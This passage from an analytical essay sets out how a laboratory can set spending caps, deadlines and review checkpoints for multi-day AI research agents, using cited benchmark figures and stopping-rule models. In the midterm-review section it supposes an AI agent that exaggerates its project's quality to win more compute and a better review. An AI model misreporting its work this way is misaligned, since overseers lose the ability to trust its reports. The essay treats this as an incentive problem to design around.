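The table shows how the budget changes with the success rate of good projects. The prior is 0.5, and V and c stay at $120,000 and $1,000.

| Success rate λ per day | Cutoff | Budget | Good projects that succeed in time | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | $15,700 (15.7 days) | 96% | $47,200 |
| 0.1 | 8% | $24,000 (24.0 days) | 91% | $38,000 |
| 0.05 | 17% | $32,200 (32.2 days) | 80% | $23,900 |
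| 0.02 | 42% | $16,800 (16.8 days) | 29% | $1,600 |
| 0.015 | 56% | $0 | 0% | $0 |

The budget first rises as λ falls, because a week without success is weaker evidence against a project that would be slow anyway. But each day is also less likely to bring success, and eventually this effect outweighs the first. The budget peaks at about $33,400, when a good project takes 26 days on average. Once λ falls below about 0.017, even the first day costs more than it returns on average, so the principal should spend nothing.

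The projects in the top row and the 0.02 row have almost the same budget, though the first is worth thirty times as much as the second. The right budget is therefore a poor guide to how much a project is worth.

Misjudging λ costs little as long as the project is worth starting. If the principal assumes λ is 0.1 and sets the budget at $24,000, she loses about $2,100 of her possible gain if λ is actually 0.2, $1,000 if it is 0.05, and less than $300 if it is 0.02. But if λ is 0.01, she loses $9,900 on average on a project she should have refused. She should therefore put more effort into finding out whether λ is high enough to make the project worth starting than into measuring it exactly.

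Cheaper computing has a less obvious effect. Halving c to $500 a day lengthens the run to 31.4 days but cuts the budget to about $15,700, the same sum as in the top row. What matters for the budget is the ratio c/λ, the average cost of a success in a good project. It is $10,000 in the example, and it falls to $5,000 whether the price halves or the success rate doubles. The cutoff is this cost divided by V. (In Guo's model, halving the price lengthens the run further, to 35.0 days, because a good project goes on using computing after its first success and so becomes more valuable too.)

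### Estimating the prior and the success rate

The record of similar work is the natural source for a prior. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's own researchers published in November. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The type of task mattered even more than its length. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

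If two projects in the example had priors of 0.79 and 0.25, their budgets would be $37,200 and $13,000. One average for all kinds of work would be badly wrong for both. These tasks are much shorter than a research project, though, and a project that needs several of them to succeed may have a lower prior than any single task.

Such figures also go out of date quickly. The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23 percent in March. A laboratory would set a budget of $11,900 if it used the March figure as its prior, and $22,400 if it used the October figure. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so part of the rise may come from easier or better-chosen tasks.

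Success rates can also include tasks where people helped the agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figures leave out those whose outcome was uncertain. For a run that nobody will supervise, the principal should use the success rate without human help.

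A success rate of this kind doesn't separate the prior from λ. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five award-winning machine-learning papers, removed the proposed method from each paper's code, and asked an agent running GPT-5 to invent one that beat the remaining baselines. The agent succeeded in one of 15 runs, each lasting up to a day. Perhaps one task in fifteen was within its reach and it could solve that task quickly, or perhaps all of them were within reach and each would have taken about two weeks on average. At the example's prices, it would be best to stop after a day or two under the first explanation, but to continue until the agent succeeds under the second. With so few runs, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 32 percent.

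The laboratory can estimate the success rate λ and the prior separately from the timing of past successes. If 32 of a hundred past runs succeeded by day 10 and 43 by day 20, the second ten days produced about a third as many successes as the first. Under a constant rate, that ratio equals e^(−10λ), so λ is about 0.107. The prior is then 0.49, and the budget for a similar project is $22,700. If the counts had been 29 and 46, λ would be 0.053, the prior 0.70 and the budget $47,500. A hundred runs are hardly enough, since changing each count by three more than doubles the budget. The laboratory also has to run the tests for the full twenty days, because a run that the agent abandoned on day 5 contains no information about day 15.

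### Ranking projects before running them

Past averages don't show whether a new proposal is strong or weak. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares candidate experiments before an agent runs them. They found that language models forecast absolute results unreliably, so they had the models judge only which of two candidates would do better.

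When the models reasoned about the plans, the code and earlier results, they chose correctly 65 to 67 percent of the time. A combination of three models reached 69 percent. Letting the system run small pilot experiments before choosing raised its accuracy to 79 percent with five minutes of computing, 83 percent with half an hour and 84 percent with four hours.

A ranking only orders projects, so even the top one may be bad. The principal therefore has to start with the average prior of past projects and adjust it up or down for each project according to its rank. Suppose two independent proposals each have a prior of 0.5, and a ranker picks the good one 69 percent of the time when only one is good. The preferred proposal then has a prior of about 0.60 and the other about 0.40, so their budgets become $27,800 and $20,100 instead of $24,000 each.

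The ranking is worth more if the laboratory can fund only one of the two projects. The preferred project earns $50,100 on average, $12,100 more than a random pick. With five-minute pilots, that gain rises to about $18,400. A modest ability to pick better projects is therefore worth much more than the exact choice of deadline, which affects earnings by a few hundred or a few thousand dollars.

Whether rankers can do this for whole projects is uncertain. Foster and colleagues compared variants of one program within an agent's search and excluded near-ties, which would have been the hardest pairs to rank. They also built the ranker into a working agent that had 24 hours on one processor for each task. The ranker raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 with pilots. With or without pilots, the new agent reached the original agent's final score in about 15 hours. The improvement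 was barely statistically significant.

Picking better experiments within a run also makes the agent faster. If the same speed-up applied to the example, λ would rise from 0.1 to about 0.16, and the budget for a project with even odds would fall to $18,100. A laboratory that improves its agent this way should recalculate the budget instead of letting the agent use the time it saves.

### What a day costs and what a discovery is worth

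OpenAI's spending figures show how easily a laboratory could misread c. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI's September report put the mid-August figures at just over $600 and $7,000. Emberson describes the recent growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

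These sums differ from the daily cost of one project because a researcher may run several agents at once on different projects, and the value of agent use excludes the processors that run the experiments. Rising use also doesn't mean that a given piece of work has become more expensive. The principal should estimate c from the bills for comparable projects, including model calls, processors and any human supervision.

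List prices are a fair measure of the compute's cost if the laboratory could have sold the same capacity to customers. The cost is lower if the processors would otherwise stand idle, and it may be higher if another team is waiting for them.

At $2,400 a day with λ unchanged, the example's budget would be $33,300 and last only 13.9 days. At $23,000 a day, even a project that is certainly good would return $12,000 a day, so the principal should not start it. As with copies of an agent, the budget stays the same if successes speed up in proportion to spending, so the principal needs evidence of that speedup before she allows higher spending.

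V is usually the vaguest input, but the budget depends on it only through a logarithm. Doubling V to $240,000 raises the budget from $24,000 to $31,400, and multiplying the original V by ten only doubles the budget. The cost of getting the result some other way sets an upper limit on V. If a human team could certainly deliver the discovery just as soon for $60,000, the principal shouldn't value the agent's success at more than that, and the budget falls to $16,100. She should also subtract the cost of checking the agent's result from V.

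### Does the success rate stay constant?

The formula assumes that a good project is as likely to succeed on day 20 as on day 1. But agents' progress often flattens. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that average performance stopped improving after about nine hours. The success rate may have fallen, for example because the agent had reached the limit of the text it could keep in view, a problem they identified. But a constant rate would also produce a plateau if the agent had finished the feasible tasks and only infeasible ones were left.

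ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) has much more data, from about 38,000 hours of work by five models on 134 tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed a smooth curve,

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the highest attainable score, t_mid is the time at which the average reaches half of it, and β determines how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average score up to 12 hours to within about one point on a scale of 100. Individual tasks looked nothing like this. Some improved steadily, while others stayed flat for hours and then jumped, or went backwards. A laboratory might therefore forecast the progress of a hundred projects from their first few hours, but not the fate of any one of them.

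We can't tell from the average curve whether λ is constant. *EdgeBench* explains the curve's shape by supposing that each solved part of a task helps to unlock others, so the success rate changes during the work. But if β is 1, we would get exactly the same curve if each task had its own constant rate, with many slow tasks and a few fast ones.

Differences in success rates among good projects are enough to change the stopping rule. Suppose the rates in the example are exponentially distributed, still averaging 0.1 a day. The fast projects succeed first, so the good projects still running after t days are mostly slow, with an average rate of 1/(10+t). With a prior of 0.5, the principal should now stop on day 20. A project still running then has a one in four chance of being good, well above the old cutoff of 1/12, but even a good one would succeed at an average rate of only once in thirty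 days. A third of the good projects end as false stops, compared with 9 percent before. Keeping the 24-day deadline would lose the principal only about $270 per project, but waiting for the probability to reach 1/12 would keep projects running far too long.

The rate can also start low. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. All six used the same language model and differed only in how they searched. Two found improvements early, while two others started slowly and made more of their gains in the second half of the run. The top two agents, one from each group, had almost equal average improvements of 0.192 and 0.193 on a common scale.

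If an agent needs five days to set up the example's project and cannot succeed before then, the lack of success during those days is not evidence against the project. With a prior of 0.5, the deadline moves to day 29.0 and the budget becomes $29,000. The set-up cost also raises the minimum prior at which the project is worth starting from 1/12 (about 8 percent) to about 19 percent. Once the five days are over, the principal's cutoff is 1/12 again.

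Zou and colleagues also found that simple searches, which keep any change that helps, did well when improvements were common and got stuck when they were rare. An agent that switched to a broader search when progress stopped beat all six. A flat stretch may therefore be a reason to change the method before ending the run. λ depends on the agent and the problem, and it also changes with the model. *EdgeBench* reports that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months, so an estimate of λ from last spring is probably too low.

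### Budgets in practice

Published tests of research agents limit different things, as the table shows.

| Test | Clock time | Model spending | Experiments and processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | 12 to 24 hours | $10 to $20 | One processor |
| FML-bench | No fixed limit, usually a few days | No limit | 100 experiments of up to 40 minutes each, on one processor |
| Foster and colleagues | 24 hours | No limit | One processor |
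| EdgeBench | 12 hours, with some runs of 28 or 72 | No limit stated | Varies by task |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Six days | $3,000 | Separate processor credit |

Garikaparthi and colleagues list other benchmarks that cost from about $1 to about $466 a run, the highest being PaperBench, in which agents reproduce published papers. Researchers choose such limits partly to keep their tests affordable, not to estimate what a discovery is worth. In the example, a one-day cap would suit a project with a prior of about 9 percent, which is barely worth starting. At even odds, it would suit a problem that a good idea solves in under four hours on average. A laboratory that copies a benchmark's time limit for an open-ended project will probably stop much too early.

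### Why one cap is not enough

A cap in dollars matches the theory most closely, because c is the total cost of a day's work. But it becomes wrong when prices change. If the price of computing halves at launch, $24,000 pays for 48 days, although the principal now wants only 31.4. A cap of 24 days would be too short. Tokens and processor hours measure the amount of work more steadily than dollars do, but the principal still has to recalculate caps in those units when prices change.

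An agent can also overspend on whatever the rule leaves out. FML-bench limits an agent to 100 experiments and lets it use any number of tokens thinking between them. That is sensible for comparing search strategies, but a laboratory that pays for the tokens would have no cap on its bill. Zou and colleagues found no significant link between token cost and final results. However, all their runs had the same number of experiments, so the finding doesn't show whether a longer run would have helped. Processor hours need their own limit because processors may be scarce even when money isn't, and one agent's experiments can delay everyone else's.

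A limit on clock time protects against an agent that hangs or waits while it uses almost no compute, and against a result that arrives too late to be useful. But clock time is a poor measure of evidence. If an agent spends half of a 24-day run waiting for processors, it has done only twelve days of work, too few to justify giving up on a project with a prior of 0.5. The principal should update her estimate based on the work done and use the time limit only as a backstop.

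The separate caps on model calls and processor hours also have to leave room for spending to shift within the total. If an average day uses $400 of model calls and 200 processor hours at $3 each, a 24-day run uses $9,600 of model calls and 4,800 processor hours, for a total of $24,000. If she sets the separate caps at exactly those amounts, an agent that reasons a little more than average and runs fewer experiments will reach the model-call cap and stop early with money left. She can instead keep the total at $24,000 and allow up to $12,000 of model calls and 6,000 processor hours. The agent can then shift spending as the project requires, the total still ends an ordinary run at the intended point, and the separate caps stop a run only if its spending becomes badly unbalanced.

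## Which checkpoint rule matches the optimal cutoff?

The cutoff of 1/12 assumes that the principal watches a run continuously and can stop it at any moment. Most principals check only at intervals, and the agent keeps spending in between. At each checkpoint, the principal therefore has to decide whether to fund all the work until the next one.

Let Δ be the length of a block in days and p the probability, at its start, that the project is good. A good project brings the discovery within the block with probability 1−e^(−λΔ). If work ends as soon as that happens, the agent works for (1−e^(−λΔ))/λ days on average, so the block earns the principal (1−e^(−λΔ))(V−c/λ). On a bad project she loses the full cost, cΔ. She should fund the next block if

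p(1−e^(−λΔ))(V−c/λ) > (1−p)cΔ.

She only needs to look one block ahead. The probability p keeps falling as long as nothing succeeds, so if the next block isn't worth funding, no later one will be. For very short blocks, the condition for funding the next one reduces to λpV > c, which is the continuous cutoff.

With a discovery worth $120,000 and work costing $1,000 a day, as before, a week's work earns $55,400 on average if the project is good and loses $7,000 if it is bad. The cutoff rises from 8.3 to 11.2 percent because the principal has to fund the whole week even though p falls during it. A project with a prior of 0.5 still has a 19.8 percent chance of being good on day 14, so it gets a third week. On day 21 the chance is 10.9 percent and the run ends, three days earlier than under continuous watching.

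The table compares review intervals for this project. The last column assumes that nobody notices a success until the next review, so the agent keeps spending until then.

| Time between reviews | Cutoff | Stop if nothing has succeeded | Net gain if a success ends the run at once | Net gain if the run continues to the next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 8.3% | Day 24.0 | $38,000 | $38,000 |
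| 1 day | 8.7% | Day 24 | $38,000 | $37,800 |
| 7 days | 11.2% | Day 21 | $37,800 | $36,100 |
| 14 days | 14.5% | Day 28 | $37,700 | $33,600 |
| 30 days | 22.3% | Day 30 | $37,300 | $27,000 |

Stopping near the optimal cutoff rather than exactly at it costs only about $750 per project, even with monthly reviews. Noticing a success late costs much more, and with weekly reviews a discovery goes unnoticed for 3.9 days on average. If a program can recognise a success, it should check for one every day, even if people review the run less often.

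If only a person can recognise a success, the best interval also depends on what each review costs. Of the intervals in the table, daily reviews are best if each costs less than about $120, and weekly reviews are best if each costs between about $120 and about $3,200.

Software can also end a run between reviews, so a $24,000 spending cap restores the original deadline. The principal then needs checkpoints mainly to judge evidence that a spending meter can't record.

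### Funding before and after a midterm review

Such evidence is usually noisy, and the agent may want more funding whatever the evidence shows. If an agent always wants to continue, the principal learns nothing about the project from its decision to do so. *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (Liu, 2026) shows that the principal can still learn something from such an agent if a review is coming.

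In Liu's model, the principal funds a project in two stages, with a public review between them that is either good or bad. The agent knows the project's quality, a number between 0 and 1, and wants as much total funding as possible. The principal wants the funding in each stage to match the quality, and her loss grows with the square of the mismatch. Suppose her ideal funding in each stage is $10,000 times the quality, every quality is equally likely, and the chance of a good review equals the quality. The best rule works as follows for two of the qualities the agent could report.

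| Reported quality | First stage | Second stage after a good review | Second stage after a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $4,500 | $7,500 | $3,500 |
| 3/4 | $5,500 | $6,500 | $2,500 |

The better project gets more money at first and less after a bad review. In this example, it also gets less after a good one. The stages add up to $12,000 after a good review and $8,000 after a bad one, whatever the agent reported, so the agent has no reason to lie. The report only affects when the money arrives, which matters to the principal but not to the agent.

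The principal gains by using the report early, when she knows least. This makes the match worse in the second stage, but by then the review has narrowed the range of likely qualities, so the same distortion does less damage. Compared with having no review, the review alone reduces her expected loss by a sixth, and asking the agent as well raises that reduction only to a fifth.

For other distributions of quality, the gap between funding after a good review and after a bad one can widen as the reported quality rises. The wider gap discourages exaggeration because a strong project is likely to pass its review, while a weak project reported as strong will probably fail and get the lower funding. Liu proves that first-stage funding never falls as quality rises and that funding after a bad review never rises. Funding after a good review can rise with quality over part of the range, but it does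 not keep rising up to the highest quality.

The principal must commit to the rule because the agent's report reveals the quality. Once an agent has truthfully reported 3/4, she would like to spend $7,500 in the second stage even if the review is bad, but the rule allows her only $2,500. If agents expected her to break the rule, they would all claim high quality. Guo's deadline is time-consistent, so it doesn't need this commitment.

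Two features of AI research make Liu's rule harder to use. If weak projects are common enough, the rule takes money back from a project that claimed high quality and then failed its review, but a laboratory can't recover computing the agent has already used. Liu also notes that better-funded projects may pass the review more easily. An AI agent with a larger first block can run more experiments and pick the best, so exaggerating its project's quality would give it a better chance of a good review as well as more money. Liu suggests that the principal might then hold back some funding until after the review.

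### Two stopping rules tested on agents

*GainCtrl* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule based on how much an attempt can still improve on the best result so far. Agents could make up to 15 separate attempts at a task, and only the best score counted. At each checkpoint, a small predictor used the agent's actions and the scores it had received to estimate the expected improvement from continuing the attempt. If the estimate was at or below a threshold, the attempt ended and the next one began from scratch.

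The researchers replayed past runs and chose the threshold that saved the most tokens while lowering the average best score by no more than a set allowance. They then tested it on 27,000 recorded attempts by three models in three simulated environments (an online shop, a household and a set of school science experiments). With an allowance of 2 percent and 15 attempts, the rule kept between 95.5 and 98.8 percent of the full score and saved between 37 and 73 percent of the tokens. In six of the nine pairings of model and environment, the loss on new tasks was larger than 2 percent, so the principal can't rely on an allowance set on past runs to limit the loss on new ones.

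Like the optimal cutoff, this rule compares what further work might bring with a fixed threshold and ignores what the agent has already spent. But the optimal cutoff also depends on what the further work will cost. If two runs would each gain $5,000 on average by continuing to the end, but one would cost another $2,000 and the other another $20,000, the principal should continue the first and stop the second. GainCtrl would treat them alike. The difference matters little in the tests, where no attempt lasted more than 30 steps, but it would matter in a project that might need another month.

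GainCtrl also relies on scores from the environment, but a research agent often produces its own. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need changes where reliable intermediate feedback is missing.

*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stopping rule in work much closer to AI research. Its system searches for the best way to train a small language model by reinforcement learning. One agent proposes settings for each training run, which occupies 32 or 64 processors for hours. Every 15 minutes, a second agent compares the current run's validation score with that of the best run so far and decides whether to let the current run continue.

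Across four tasks, the second agent ended 62.1 percent of the runs early. Fang and colleagues estimate that this reduced processor use by 40 to 60 percent. On one task they repeated the search without early stopping. Final accuracy was 82.8 percent without early stopping and 82.2 percent with it, a difference that chance could explain, but the search without it was only 29 percent as efficient in its use of computing.

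The second agent's instructions are to continue a run when in doubt. It may not stop a run before the tenth training step, and after that it may stop only if the run has no realistic chance of beating the best score. The instructions don't account for the price of processor time. Under the theory, a run with a 5 percent chance of a valuable improvement should continue when processors are cheap but stop when they are expensive enough.

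A stopped run here also keeps the results it has already achieved. On the task just mentioned, the winning strategy came from a run that the second agent had stopped. A false stop therefore loses less than in the running example, where an unfinished project is worth nothing. Nobody completed the stopped runs, so we don't know how many were false stops. The validation score was also an imperfect guide, since on another task it kept rising while accuracy on the hidden test questions fell.

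### How false stops build up

A good run has to pass every review, so the error rate of a review schedule depends on how much the reviews' errors overlap as well as on each review's error rate. Suppose each of two reviews passes 98 percent of good runs. As Ruan and colleagues point out, the two together pass 98 percent if they reject the same good runs, but only 96 percent if they reject different ones.

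Frequent reviews make this worse. In the running example, suppose each review has a 2 percent chance of wrongly stopping a good project that is still under way, independently of earlier reviews. With weekly reviews and a final stop on day 21, these mistakes lower the share of good projects that succeed from 88 to 87 percent. With daily reviews and a final stop on day 24, they lower it from 91 to 79 percent. A laboratory should therefore check for successes often but rarely review whether to stop unfinished projects.

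It can also set all the review thresholds together, as Ruan and colleagues did for their probes. When they had to keep 90 percent of the successes, making every review equally strict saved at most 8 percent of the tokens, far less than their jointly chosen thresholds saved.

Even a limit on false stops across the whole schedule may not hold on new work. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to estimate a run's risk of failure from the coding agent's last three actions and their results. The monitor checked each run at the fifth step and every third step after that. The researchers set the threshold so that all the checks together would stop at most 5 percent of successful runs in a calibration set. The monitor then stopped 1.0 percent of successful runs on one benchmark and 27.8 percent on another, although it ranked failures about equally well on both.

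Part of the explanation may be that successful runs on the second benchmark were longer, with a median of 16 steps instead of 13, and so were checked more times. Liang and colleagues also suspect that the scores had shifted. A research project lasts far longer than either kind of run, so a laboratory that uses a threshold set on short tasks should expect more false stops than it planned for.

They also work out when a monitor pays for itself. Let g be the share of spending that it avoids, m its own cost as a share of the original spending, and r the share of successes that it stops. The cost of each remaining success falls if

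g > m + r.

This condition sets the value of a success equal to the cost of producing it. In the running example, an average success costs about $36,000 to produce but is worth $120,000, or 3.3 times as much, so the principal should require g > m + 3.3r.

The monitor passes the stricter test on the first benchmark but fails it on the second. On the first, it saved about 5 percent of the spending after subtracting its own cost, more than the 3.3 percent required at the example's values. On the second, it saved about 45 percent, but it made so many false stops that it would have needed to save 92 percent. The second result is still a success by Liang and colleagues' measure, because the cost per solved task fell by 24 percent. Their measure is reasonable for routine repairs, where the next task is as good as the last, but not for a project that might produce a rare discovery.

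A monitor that predicts failures better can also cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5 predicted failures best of all the monitors tested, but on one set of runs it avoided 16 percent of the spending and used 45 percent on its own checks.

### A checkpoint procedure for a multi-day run

The steps below apply these results to the running example. A step marked "proved" follows mathematically from the model's assumptions, one marked "tested" has been measured on AI agents, and one marked "judgement" has neither kind of support.

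1. Before launch, the principal writes down the prior, λ, V and c and turns them into a spending cap that software enforces. With a prior of 0.5 the cap is $24,000. If she knows only that priors are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, and agents with worse projects tend to quit first, it is $29,400. *Proved* as the best single deadline in the model. The four inputs are *judgements*.

2. A program looks for a success every day, and a person reviews the run every week. The value of noticing success quickly is *proved* in the example. Weekly human reviews are a *judgement* that depends on what a review costs.

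3. Before the cap, a reviewer may stop the run only for reasons listed at launch, such as a probe's warning or a forecast of failure like those that Lin and colleagues tested. One limit on false stops covers all the reviews together. *Tested*, but on tasks much shorter than research. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the schedule keeps at least 98 percent of successes takes at least 149 successful runs, so most laboratories will have to treat the limit as a *judgement*.

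4. Only a verified milestone extends the deadline, by an amount fixed in advance. The earlier extension of 9.2 days doesn't apply unchanged to a project that reaches milestones on its way to a single discovery. A quiet day then counts against the project twice, because it has brought neither a milestone nor the discovery. With milestone rates of 0.2 a day for good projects and 0.05 for bad ones, each milestone adds 5.5 days. The first deadline moves forward from day 24 to somewhere between days 10 and 14, because a good project would probably have shown something by then. *Proved* if both rates are right, milestones and discoveries arrive independently, and nobody inflates the count.

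5. Someone who gains nothing from an extension verifies the milestone with fresh seeds and unseen data. A person also reads the argument. The experts who rejected the papers by Kirgis and colleagues' agents found faults that matching numbers to files would miss. One thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work. Automatic checks of numbers are *tested*. How many reruns and how much expert time a milestone deserves is a *judgement*.

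6. When the deadline arrives, the principal considers a different model before she abandons the project. In the earlier example with two model families, she gives the first $13,000 and the second up to $9,800, and sets both amounts at launch. A new copy of the same model gets no new budget. The amounts are *proved* for the abilities assumed in that example. Tests on coding tasks support trying a different model, and Liang and colleagues mention a system, SWE-Router, that reads part of a coding run and decides whether to move it to a stronger model. Applying this to research is a *judgement*.

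7. The principal requires a minimum run only if free trials have shown that the agent quits too early. For an agent with a third of her benefit-cost ratio, the minimum of 18.6 days is *proved* in the model if the agent works properly until then. At each weekly review, the reviewer lifts the minimum if the agent has stopped running new experiments. That check is a *judgement*.

8. The laboratory picks one in twenty of the runs that reach the deadline at random and lets them continue for ten more days. Each continuation loses about $3,400 on average, or $170 when spread over all the runs that reach the deadline. In return, the laboratory learns how many good projects its deadline ends, which the records of stopped runs can never show. The cost is *proved* in the example, and the choice of one in twenty is a *judgement*.
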